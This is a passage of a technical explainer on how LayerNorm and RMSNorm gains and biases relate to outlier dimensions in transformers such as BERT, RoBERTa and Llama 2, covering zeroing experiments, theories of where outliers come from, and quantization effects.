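# Normalization gains and outlier dimensions in transformers

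## What normalization layers, gains and biases do in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes one vector of numbers per token through a stack of layers. Normalization layers throughout the stack rescale each vector to a standard size, then multiply each coordinate by its own learned number, called the gain. Some also add a learned offset to each coordinate, called the bias.

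In many trained transformers, a few coordinates have values far larger than the rest, and they are the same coordinates for almost every token. These outlier dimensions make models harder to compress, because storing numbers at low precision requires fitting a whole group of values to one scale, and a few extreme values use up most of its range. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that clipping the large values to avoid this severely degrades the model.

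Researchers have disagreed about whether the gains cause outliers. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) located the outliers of BERT, a text encoder from Google, in unusually large gains and biases. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested layer normalization as the source of outliers in their own model and ruled it out. The two groups measured different things in differently built networks, so comparing their results requires some definitions.

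### The residual stream and its blocks

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector that a transformer carries for each token as a residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a row from a learned lookup table. Each block then computes an output from the stream and adds it back. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of other tokens, while a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Each layer has one block of each type, so the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B contain 64 blocks. Leaving normalization aside, the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and all the block outputs so far, and a large value stays in its coordinate until a later block adds something that cancels it.

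A block interacts with the residual stream only through matrices. It "reads" by multiplying the stream vector by one matrix and "writes" by multiplying its own result by another. These are full matrices, so every entry of the product is a weighted sum of all the input entries, and the matrix structure gives no special role to any single coordinate, such as coordinate 300.

### LayerNorm and RMSNorm, term by term

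Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older of the two common normalization layers, LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ of width $d$, coordinate $i$ of the output is

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_i,\qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2 .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gain is $\gamma_i$ and the bias is $\beta_i$.

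Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributes little and left it out. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square alone:

$$y_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}.$$

LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree exactly when the mean is zero. Zhang and Sennrich reported that RMSNorm achieved results comparable to LayerNorm's with running times 7% to 64% shorter, and Llama 2 uses it. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) defines RMSNorm without the learned bias.

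Both formulas divide all $d$ coordinates of a token by the same denominator and multiply each coordinate $i$ by its own gain. The denominator changes from token to token, while the gains are the same for every token. A single large coordinate raises the denominator and so shrinks every other normalized value. Multiplying the whole stream vector by ten does not change the RMSNorm output, because the division removes overall size and keeps the ratios between coordinates. In RMSNorm only the gain can change those ratios, but in LayerNorm the mean subtraction and the bias can change them too.

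Training starts every gain at 1, so a finished model's gain of 3 or 0.01 is something that training produced.

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that LayerNorm's mean subtraction projects the vector onto a hyperplane, and the division then places it on a sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm skips the projection, and its gains stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the coordinates.

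A designer can put the normalization in either of two places, writing $F$ for a block:

- post-norm: $x \leftarrow \mathrm{Norm}(x+F(x))$
- pre-norm: $x \leftarrow x+F(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$

The original transformer and BERT use post-norm. GPT-2, Llama and most current models use pre-norm, with one final normalization before the prediction. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the pre-norm computation step by step. A post-norm gain rescales the residual stream itself, whereas a pre-norm gain rescales only the copy passed to a block. This difference has a large effect on outliers.

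### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

An outlier dimension is a fixed coordinate whose magnitude is far above the others for most tokens. Papers quantify this differently. *LLM.int8()* (2022), a paper on running transformers in 8-bit arithmetic, requires a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions, which is much looser than "most tokens". Elhage, Lasenby and Olah required only a residual stream value above 6, and found 20 to 60 such dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. Kovaleva and colleagues used the weights instead. For most of their BERT models, they called a dimension an outlier if its gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half of the layers.

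Unlike an outlier dimension, a massive activation is an extreme value that appears in a fixed coordinate at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) require a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In one hidden state of LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four among roughly 40,000 values. These were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first period or line break. The largest was about 2,000, while the median was 0.2. When they applied the *LLM.int8()* criteria to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, they found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions respectively, none of which contained massive activations.

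Massive activations and outlier dimensions can overlap. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found that coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 at the first token and is also persistently large at most other tokens, so it is both a site of massive activations and an outlier dimension (which they call a "residual sink"). Qwen3-Next has an outlier dimension without prominent massive activations. Its coordinate 1572 stands above all others across tokens, but its largest residual stream value is 38.5. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the two phenomena as distinct.

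BERT's outliers are harder to classify. Qiu and colleagues say that these outliers largely correspond to massive activations, but Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally high magnitudes at the outlier dimensions they identified in up to 95% of input tokens, which fits the definition of an outlier dimension much better.

### Three places to measure an outlier

A coordinate can look extreme at one point of the computation and ordinary at the next. Someone measuring it can take its value in the residual stream, after the division (the normalized value), or after the gain and any bias. Take a vector of width 768, the width of BERT-base, with one coordinate at 20 and the other 767 at 1. Its root mean square is

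$$\sqrt{\frac{767\cdot 1^2+20^2}{768}}=\sqrt{1.52}\approx 1.23 .$$

RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square. The table shows how the layer changes the large coordinate for two possible values of its gain, with all other gains set to 1.

| Point of measurement | Large coordinate | Each other coordinate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| After division | 16.2 | 0.81 | 20 |
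| After a gain of 1.6 | 26.0 | 0.81 | 32 |
| After a gain of 0.3 | 4.9 | 0.81 | 6 |

With a threshold of 6, the coordinate is an outlier both in the stream and after division. A gain of 0.3 then brings it below the threshold but leaves the stream unchanged. The outlier also makes the other coordinates smaller after division, since they would have been 1 without it.

For the same vector, LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of 1.02, which leaves the 767 ordinary coordinates close to zero. The large coordinate then comes out at 27.7, the maximum possible for any coordinate at this width. If half of the ordinary coordinates had been +1 and half −1, the mean would have been close to zero and LayerNorm would also have given about 16.2 for the large coordinate.

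A bias also affects values measured after the gain. It adds the same amount for every token, so a bias of 10 makes a coordinate large even where the normalized value is zero. Kovaleva and colleagues found that gain and bias both contribute to the high values in BERT's LayerNorm output, in proportions that vary by layer. Because BERT uses post-norm, this output is also the stream that the next block reads. In a pre-norm model the two are separate, and the outliers that Sun and colleagues report for LLaMA2 are values in the stream before any gain has acted on them.

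### Kurtosis

Thresholds such as 6 are arbitrary, and many papers therefore report kurtosis, a measure of how heavy-tailed a set of values is. Under the usual definition it is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their average second power:

$$\mathrm{kurt}(x)=\frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah argue that if features lie in random directions, a token's coordinates in the residual stream should look like samples from a Gaussian, which has kurtosis 3. They computed the kurtosis over each token's coordinates and averaged it over many tokens. In their model it was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors. The heavy tails therefore depended on the coordinate basis of the residual stream.

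Kurtosis depends heavily on how it is computed. One can take the values of a single token, pool all tokens, or first average each coordinate over tokens. One can also subtract the mean or leave it in, and some conventions subtract 3 from the result so that a Gaussian scores zero. For the vector from the table, kurtosis is 766 with the mean subtracted and about 91 without. Kurtosis values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the methods match.

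Kurtosis also depends on whether it is measured before or after the gain. Dividing all coordinates by one number doesn't change it, but a gain can change it a lot. In the version without mean subtraction, a gain of 1.6 raises the example's kurtosis from 91 to about 251, and a gain of 0.3 lowers it to 2.5.

### Why a coordinate-wise gain is a natural suspect

Suppose we rotate the residual stream, replacing $x$ with $Rx$ for a rotation matrix $R$, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to compensate. Every block then receives the same numbers as before, so the network computes the same function. The root mean square also stays the same, because rotation preserves length. This is what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues mean when they say that the stream has no privileged basis.

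If the coordinates are arbitrary in this sense, a large feature should spread over all of them, with about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each. At width $d = 768$, a vector in a typical direction would need a length of about 550 to have a value of 20 in one coordinate, while a vector along that coordinate's axis needs a length of only 20. Persistent outliers in fixed coordinates therefore mean that something in the architecture or the training makes individual coordinates special.

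Per-dimension gains act on each coordinate of the residual stream separately, and few other parts of the network do. The nonlinear functions inside a feed-forward block also act on one number at a time, but those numbers are the block's internal neurons, which come after the reading matrix. LayerNorm's mean subtraction singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so it gives no reason for coordinate 300 to grow rather than 301.

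The suspicion that gains help outliers form is weaker for pre-norm models, at least, because a pre-norm gain comes directly before a reading matrix and can be multiplied into it without changing the function. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gain out of its RMSNorm formula for this reason. A pre-norm gain could therefore help outliers form only by changing how training proceeds. Adam, the standard optimizer, also acts coordinate by coordinate during training, scaling each weight's update separately. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute the outliers to Adam.

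### Four claims that need different evidence

"Gains cause outliers" can mean several things, and a result that supports one reading may say nothing about the others.

The weakest reading is that outlier dimensions have unusual gains, which anyone can check in a trained model's weights. This is a correlation, and "unusual" includes very small gains as well as very large ones. If a paper identifies outlier dimensions by their unusual gains, as Kovaleva and colleagues did, the claim is true by construction, and the paper has to show separately that activations in those dimensions are large.

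The claim that gains enlarge outliers concerns a single step in the network's computation, so one can test it by comparing the outlier coordinate's size relative to the other coordinates just before and just after the gain is applied. In the worked example, a gain of 1.6 increases this relative size and a gain of 0.3 reduces it, although both gains would be unusual in a model whose other gains are near 1.

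Only retraining can test the stronger claim that outliers fail to form without gains. Setting a gain to zero in a finished model shows how much the model depends on that coordinate, but not how the coordinate became large. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah retrained with one learned scale for all dimensions and no mean subtraction, the activations still had heavy tails.

Under pre-norm, gains alone cannot produce outliers in the residual stream, because a pre-norm gain never multiplies the stream. The embedding or some block has to supply the large value. Sun and colleagues traced the massive activations of several Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks, chiefly feed-forward ones. Under post-norm, a gain of 20 would directly turn a normalized value of 1 into a stream value of 20, but that would not explain why training moved the gain from 1 to 20. Qiu and colleagues trained networks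 that keep per-dimension gains and biases but replace the shared division with a function of each coordinate alone. These networks had far smaller outliers, which is some evidence against gains being sufficient. However, the version without any added gating converged only at a much lower learning rate than the baseline's, so the learning rate may also have affected the comparison.

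## Gains and biases at the outlier dimensions of BERT-family models

Most of the evidence linking gains and biases to outliers comes from BERT and its close relatives. These models use post-norm, so a gain rescales the residual stream itself. Each BERT layer has an attention LayerNorm after the attention block and an output LayerNorm after the feed-forward block. The output LayerNorm produces the next layer's input. Another LayerNorm normalizes the embeddings before the first layer.

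### Extreme coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020) looked for extreme coordinates in BERT-base and in RoBERTa-base, Facebook's retrained version of BERT. They ran 20,000 sentences from film reviews and Quora questions through each model, producing more than 3.5 million token vectors per model. In BERT-base, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of the vectors. In RoBERTa-base, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88.2%.

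They then ranked the LayerNorm parameters at these coordinates. In BERT, the attention LayerNorm's gain at 557 is among the six largest of 768 in layers 1 to 10, and the largest in layers 1 to 3. In RoBERTa, the parameter that stands out at 588 is the attention LayerNorm's bias, which is one of the two largest in every layer. At 77, it is the output LayerNorm's gain, which is among the seven largest in layers 2 to 10.

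The gains in a layer lie close together, so a high-ranking gain is not necessarily a large multiplier. In the BERT-base model that Kovaleva and colleagues measured, a gain three standard deviations above its layer's mean is only 11% to 24% larger than the mean.

### A selection rule based on the parameters

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for dimensions whose gain and bias in the output LayerNorms were both unusual in at least half of the layers, but they loosened this rule for two of their six models. For RoBERTa, whose gains have a somewhat different distribution, they lowered the threshold from three standard deviations to two. For BERT-large, they required only a third of the layers. This fits Luo and colleagues' observation that the extreme coordinate in BERT-large's activations changes with depth, from 896 in the first ten layers to 678 in the middle and 928 near the end.

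RoBERTa's outliers are more visible in its biases than in its gains. Kovaleva and colleagues' appendix lists nine dimensions with unusual biases in RoBERTa's output LayerNorms, including 77 and 588, and none with unusual gains.

An independent result on RoBERTa supports this rule. Luo and colleagues selected coordinates by activation values alone and found the same two. For BERT-base, one group found 557 and the other found 308 and 381. They probably examined different checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model). Kovaleva and colleagues note that Google's and Hugging Face's copies of BERT-base have outliers in different places and with different signs.

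Each output LayerNorm in BERT-base has between 4 and 24 gains more than three standard deviations from the mean, but dimensions 308 and 381 recur across layers more often than the others. According to the published figures, the gain and the bias both pass this threshold in eight layers for dimension 308 and in seven for dimension 381.

Training also gives the same two dimensions unusual parameters in other components. The attention LayerNorms have unusual gains and biases there, and the corresponding rows of the feed-forward block's output matrix are also unusual.

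### BERT-base's outliers often have very small gains

Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the phenomenon to high-magnitude gains and biases that interact in the same dimension throughout the model, but their layer-by-layer statistics for BERT-base do not fit that description well. The table gives the parameters of the output LayerNorms.

| Layer | Mean gain | Gain at 308 | Gain at 381 | Bias at 308 | Bias at 381 |
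|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.756 | 0.343 | 0.404 | −1.325 | 0.144 |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.400 | 0.374 | −0.678 | 0.277 |
| 3 | 0.851 | 0.408 | 0.549 | −0.070 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.811 | 0.562 | 0.388 | 0.075 | 0.114 |
| 5 | 0.840 | 0.615 | 0.360 | 0.200 | −0.083 |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.403 | −0.394 |
| 7 | 0.834 | 0.752 | 0.375 | 0.785 | −0.337 |
| 8 | 0.810 | 1.163 | 0.335 | 0.959 | 0.304 |
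| 9 | 0.831 | 1.618 | 0.262 | 0.129 | 0.695 |
| 10 | 0.801 | 1.437 | 0.254 | −0.415 | 0.258 |
| 11 | 0.817 | 1.671 | 0.185 | −0.667 | 1.234 |
| 12 | 0.633 | 0.273 | 0.536 | 0.225 | −0.021 |

Dimension 381 has one of the ten smallest gains in every layer and the smallest in layers 4 to 9. All gains started at 1, and by the end of training, dimension 381's gain in layer 11 had fallen to 0.185, less than a quarter of that layer's mean gain.

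The gain of dimension 308 is among the sixteen smallest in layers 1 to 7 and is the smallest in layer 12, but in layers 8 to 11 it is the largest of any dimension, at up to twice the mean. The claim that outliers have large gains therefore holds for one of the two dimensions in four of the twelve layers.

The biases are more consistently large. In eight of the twelve layers, the bias largest in magnitude is at dimension 308 or 381, but in layers 3 and 4 neither dimension's bias is unusually large.

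These parameters are too small to create a large outlier in a single step. After the division, the coordinates of a vector have a root mean square of 1, so a typical coordinate leaves layer 11 with a magnitude of about 0.8. The bias of 1.234 at 381 adds roughly one and a half times that. To leave layer 11 with a magnitude of 6, the threshold from *LLM.int8()*, coordinate 308 would need a normalized value of about 3.2 in the direction of its bias. That is less than the 7 or so a typical coordinate would need, but still well above average. Coordinate 381 would need a normalized value of about 26, close to the maximum of 27.7 for a vector of this width.

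Kovaleva and colleagues' heatmap of one text passage shows high values at coordinate 381 in layers 7 to 10. The output LayerNorms of layers 4 to 7 shrink any value at 381 about 22-fold relative to a coordinate with average gains, so the high values cannot simply be left over from earlier layers. The biases, the outputs of the blocks or the attention LayerNorms must raise them again.

One of their preliminary experiments makes the blocks a less obvious source. They zeroed the outlier rows of the linear layers in every transformer layer and saw no significant change in performance or in the output vectors. But they zeroed only one component at a time, so another component may have compensated.

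A recent reproduction also suggests that BERT's activations become heavy-tailed before any large gain could have caused this. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization*, measured a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Kurtosis rose from 9 at the embeddings to 73 at layer 4 and 271 at layer 11. At layer 4, both outlier dimensions in the table have small biases and gains well below the mean.

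In layer 11, the top 1% of coordinates held 55% of the total squared magnitude, so those seven or eight coordinates were on average about 11 times as large as the rest. A gain of twice the mean explains only a small part of this difference. Kaliaperumal used one random seed and 64 text samples, and did not examine the gains or identify the coordinates, so the comparison with coordinates 308 and 381 is indirect.

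Qiu and colleagues write that earlier work attributes BERT's outliers primarily to LayerNorm gains and biases. The table gives some support for this in the case of the biases, but it suggests that the gains damp the outliers in most layers.

### Zeroing the outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues' best-known result comes from testing how much these models depend on their outlier dimensions. They set the gain and bias of each outlier dimension to zero in every output LayerNorm, which is 24 numbers per dimension in a 12-layer model. They then hid 15% of the tokens in a set of Wikipedia articles and measured the model's loss in predicting them. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen dimensions and averaged the results over 1,000 draws.

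| Model | Outlier dimensions | Numbers zeroed | Loss, full model | Loss, random dimensions zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 276, 444 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 400, 427 | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 308, 381 | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| Multilingual BERT | 159, 327, 757 | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa-base | 77, 588 | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |
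| BERT-large | three dimensions | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, zeroing raises BERT-base's uncertainty from the equivalent of choosing among 10 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 93. RoBERTa's rises from about 7 to about 2,600, and its predictions become mostly nonsense. ELECTRA, XLNet and BART, which also have LayerNorm at the end of each layer, each have a few dimensions where zeroing does far more damage than elsewhere. GPT-2 does too when feed-forward weights are zeroed instead.

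Performance on specific tasks fell as well. Kovaleva and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on the tasks of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, and then zeroed both outliers. The score for rating sentence similarity fell from 88.8 to 44.7. Accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.1 to 56.2.

Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the experiment over five fine-tuning runs. BERT-base's average MNLI accuracy dropped from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random dimensions left it at 84.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 44.9%. They also found two outlier dimensions in a Vision Transformer, where accuracy at sorting images into 100 classes fell less, from 92.5% to 84.9%.

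The size of a dimension's gain is a poor predictor of how much the dimension matters. Dimension 381 has small gains in every layer, while 308 has the largest gain in four layers. Yet in Kovaleva and colleagues' runs, zeroing 381 lowered the MNLI score by 13.7 points, and zeroing 308 lowered it by 2.2. Dimension 308 matters more for sentence similarity and for predicting masked tokens.

To test whether magnitude alone explains the damage, Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base, together with the biases at the same positions. The loss rose to 2.74. Zeroing the 24 largest biases and their matching gains raised it to 3.42. Both losses are well below the 4.53 that resulted from zeroing dimensions 308 and 381 in every layer. They concluded that the damage depends both on the parameters' magnitude and on their being in the same position across layers.

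But this control overlaps with the treatment. Dimension 308 or 381 has the largest bias in eight of the twelve layers, so a list of the largest biases in the whole model probably includes many of theirs. That could be why zeroing the largest biases does more harm than zeroing the largest gains. A list of the largest gains probably includes 308 in the later layers but cannot include 381, whose gains are all below average.

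Zeroing the outliers in only the first layer or only the last layer had little or no effect. The loss grew as Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed them in more layers, working back from the last.

Fine-tuning can largely make up for the loss of these dimensions, although they are important to a network that has already learned to use them. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed both outliers in BERT-base before fine-tuning, no GLUE task lost more than 2.9 points.

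None of these experiments isolates the effect of the gain. Setting both the gain and bias to zero makes LayerNorm output zero at that coordinate for every token, which removes the coordinate regardless of what made it large. A more direct test would set the gain to the layer's mean gain and keep the bias. For dimension 381, this would make the output more sensitive to the normalized value in every layer.

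Deleting an outlier also changes the scale of the other coordinates. If the outliers account for half of a vector's variance, removing them makes the other coordinates about 1.4 times as large after the next normalization. Some of the damage may come from this change of scale rather than from losing the information in the outlier.

Luo and colleagues instead let the network run normally and zeroed the extreme coordinates only in its output vectors. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on BERT's vectors to judge the sentiment of film reviews fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. Scores for sentence similarity improved, because a huge coordinate dominates the usual similarity measure and makes almost any two vectors look alike. So the damage in the earlier zeroing experiments arises inside the network, where later blocks depend on the coordinate.

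### When the outliers appear in training

Kovaleva and colleagues also trained a BERT-medium model, with 8 layers and a width of 512, from scratch on a corpus of books and saved its parameters every 2,000 steps. After about 50,000 steps, some gains and biases began to drift from their starting values. By the end, one dimension, 417, had both a gain and a bias more than three standard deviations from the mean, and the token vectors had extreme values at the same coordinate. The published BERT-medium has two such dimensions, 400 and 427.

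The model's loss began to improve at about the same time as the parameters began to drift. Kovaleva and colleagues left open whether one caused the other. Puccetti and colleagues point out that both events coincide with the end of warm-up, the early phase of training when the learning rate rises from near zero to its full value. Larger updates could have produced both changes independently.

Puccetti and colleagues therefore looked at a longer run, using public checkpoints of another BERT-base model that cover two million training steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and zeroed its outlier dimensions, 218 and 674. Zeroing 218 lowered accuracy from about step 80,000 onward, while zeroing 674 lowered it only in later checkpoints. The drop in accuracy grew until about one million steps and then fluctuated. These results show how much the model relies on the dimensions, but not whether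 the parameters or the activations changed first.

Training reliably produces a few outlier dimensions in these models, but their positions differ between runs. When Luo and colleagues trained their own RoBERTa-base, its extreme coordinate was 81 instead of 588, which they attributed to random initialization.

### Position, token frequency or the embedding LayerNorm

Luo and colleagues trace the outliers to positional embeddings. Attention alone does not account for word order, so BERT adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. In BERT-base, only the vector for the first position has an extreme value at coordinate 557. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 has the highest value in 99.8% of the position vectors from the fourth position onward.

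According to Luo and colleagues, LayerNorm's normalization step removes these outliers, and the gain and bias then restore them. They argue that because all tokens share the same gains and biases, the outlier appears in every token and passes up through the layers. This explanation has two problems. First, the division keeps the ratios between a token's coordinates, so it does not remove an outlier. Second, a shared gain only multiplies a token's existing value at coordinate 557, which for most tokens is not extreme. A shared bias could add the same offset to every token, but the parameter they report as large at 557 is the gain.

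They also trained a linear classifier to predict a token's position from its vector, and scored each coordinate's contribution as the magnitude of its value multiplied by the classifier's weight. The outlier coordinates scored highest. However, this scoring favours large coordinates, and the classifier had no constant term. A coordinate that is large and nearly the same for every token could score highly just by serving as one.

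Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from two RoBERTa-base models they trained on English Wikipedia for 200,000 steps, one with positional embeddings and one without. In the model with positional embeddings, coordinate 81 had the highest value in 82.6% of the vectors. They found no outliers in the other model.

But removing the positional embeddings also made the model much worse. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, was 354, compared with 4.3 for the normal model. A network without positional information processes each sentence as an unordered bag of words. The outliers may be missing because the model never learned much, particularly since they emerged in the BERT-medium run at about the time its loss began to improve. Learned positional embeddings are also not necessary for outliers in general, since Llama 2 adds no positional vectors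 to its residual stream and still has outlier dimensions.

Puccetti and colleagues propose token frequency as the origin of the outliers. They measured how strongly the magnitude at each outlier coordinate correlates with how often the token appears in the training data. In BERT-base the correlation reached about 0.5 in some layers and was much higher than for random coordinates. At dimension 381 the correlation peaked in the middle layers, where zeroing that dimension also did the most damage. At dimension 308 it was strongest in the early layers, but zeroing did the most damage near the end.

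The outliers also affect attention. BERT often directs attention from all tokens to a few very common ones, such as punctuation and the special markers that open and separate sentences. In the example Puccetti and colleagues show, zeroing the outliers removes this pattern. They suggest that this loss could explain why zeroing does so much harm.

To test whether frequency causes the outliers, they trained three BERT-medium models from the same initialization on differently prepared text:

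| Training text | MNLI accuracy, full model | After zeroing the most damaging outlier |
|---|---|---|
| A separator marker after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 |
| About a tenth as many separators | 79.2 | 47.4 |
| Separators after every sentence, many common tokens replaced by random rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 |

Making common tokens less common reduced the worst damage from 12.7 points to 2.4, as the frequency account predicts. The altered text also made the model worse overall, which Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the reduction. The model with fewer separators is hard to explain with the simplest version of the account, because its outlier became more damaging even though its training text had far fewer copies of one very frequent token. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that this model relied more heavily on its outlier because it had only one.

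They conclude that outliers come from the skewed frequencies of tokens in text rather than from the transformer architecture itself, though they list possible hidden common causes among their limitations. Consistent with this, they found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model whose vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) extends the link with frequency to more recent language models, reporting that outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens.

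Position and frequency are hard to separate in BERT because every sequence opens with the same marker, which is therefore also very frequent. When Puccetti and colleagues left the special markers out of their correlations, the overall trends stayed the same. They think both mechanisms may be at work, since in each model zeroing one of the two outliers does the most damage in middle layers and zeroing the other does the most damage in late layers. Neither explanation rules out a role for gains and biases, since skewed data could lead training to enlarge a coordinate partly through the LayerNorm parameters.

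In an August 2021 blog post, Kovaleva and colleagues argued that the embedding LayerNorm was a more likely source of the outliers than the positional embeddings. It is the only component of BERT's embedding layer with unusual values at the outlier dimension, 308, where its weight is highest. The weights of the token, positional and segment embeddings all cluster around zero. This evidence is compatible with the finding by Luo and colleagues of an extreme value in BERT's positional vector for the first position only. BERT-base has 512 positional vectors of width 768, and a single extreme value among almost 400,000 would not be visible in the histogram the blog post relies on.

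The blog post also seems to contradict the paper by Kovaleva and colleagues. They zeroed selected weights in all three embedding tables and in the LayerNorm that follows them, and report that the embedding layer does not cause the distortion in later layers. Both claims could be true if the embedding LayerNorm started the outliers during training and later layers then learned to produce them without it, but nobody has tested this.

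The paper's experiment is better evidence about the finished model than a histogram is, because it shows the effect of changing the weights. The gains in later layers support the same conclusion. The output LayerNorms of layers 1 to 7 would shrink an outlier at dimension 308 about 26-fold relative to a coordinate with average gains, so an outlier from the embedding LayerNorm would mostly fade by layer 8 unless something in those layers restored it.

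## How a gain amplifies a coordinate, and how it can be moved into the next layer

The output LayerNorms that Kovaleva and colleagues measured in BERT mostly shrink the model's outlier coordinates. But the LayerNorm after each attention block appears to amplify coordinate 308. This inference depends on how large a value LayerNorm can produce when it divides by the standard deviation.

### The largest possible normalized value

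Let $z_1,\dots,z_d$ be a vector's normalized values under LayerNorm. Ignoring $\epsilon$, they sum to zero and their squares sum to $d$. Suppose one of them is $m$. The other $d-1$ values then sum to $-m$, and their squares add up to at least $m^2/(d-1)$, the total when all of them equal $-m/(d-1)$. Therefore

$$m^2+\frac{m^2}{d-1}\le d\quad\Longrightarrow\quad |m|\le\sqrt{d-1}.$$

At width 768, LayerNorm's limit is $\sqrt{767}\approx 27.7$, and a coordinate reaches it only if all the others are equal. Two equally large coordinates can reach at most about 19.6 each, because the sum of squares is fixed. RMSNorm doesn't force the values to sum to zero, so its limit is slightly higher. *MXNorm* (McLean, Prince and colleagues, 2026) proves that this limit is $\sqrt{d}$.

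The limit doesn't depend on how large the values in the residual stream are. At width 4,096, the width of Llama 2 7B, even a stream value of 2,000 is at most 64 after the division. If a value is above the limit after the normalization layer, the excess must come from the gain or the bias.

### An amplifying gain in BERT's attention LayerNorms

In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe the gain as an amplifier of outliers. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge the sentiment of film reviews, they found that a LayerNorm's gain and its output both peak at dimension 308. The outputs range from about −60 to 0, while the biases lie between 0 and 3.

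These figures imply a gain of at least 60/27.7, or about 2.2, although Wei and colleagues do not calculate this minimum. The normalized value is at most 27.7 in magnitude, and a positive bias can only raise the output, so multiplying by the gain must bring the value to −60 or below.

The true gain is probably higher, since 2.2 would be enough only if the token's other 767 coordinates were all equal. With a gain of 3, the normalized value would be about −20, which is still an outlier by the threshold of 6. A normalized value of −3 would require a gain of 20. Wei and colleagues' plots show that milder outliers remain without the gain, so the gain enlarges a coordinate that was already large.

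Their main plot seems to show the LayerNorm after attention, although the caption does not name it. They say the amplification is especially marked there, and their plots of all twelve layers show the attention LayerNorms. In a BERT model fine-tuned on QNLI, a question-answering task, about 4% of tokens had attention LayerNorm outputs below −60 in layers 4 to 9. The output LayerNorms are an unlikely source of such values, because their largest gain at coordinate 308 in Kovaleva and colleagues' measurements is 1.671, which with its bias could produce a magnitude of at most 47.

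The two kinds of LayerNorm also respond differently to quantization, the rounding of numbers to a small set of levels. Wei and colleagues rounded the outputs to 6 bits and computed their cosine similarity with the exact outputs, where 100% means the two point in the same direction. Across three fine-tuned BERT models, the similarity was below 99% for all 36 attention LayerNorms but for only two of the 36 output LayerNorms.

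On MRPC, a test of recognizing paraphrases, the unquantized model had an accuracy of 87.8%. Quantizing everything except the attention LayerNorm outputs reduced accuracy to 83.1%, while quantizing everything except the output LayerNorm outputs reduced it to 31.9%.

### Gamma migration

Six bits allow 64 levels. Spread over a range of 60, they lie about 0.95 apart, so values much smaller than 1 mostly round to zero. Wei and colleagues reduce the range by moving the gain out of the LayerNorm, a method they call gamma migration:

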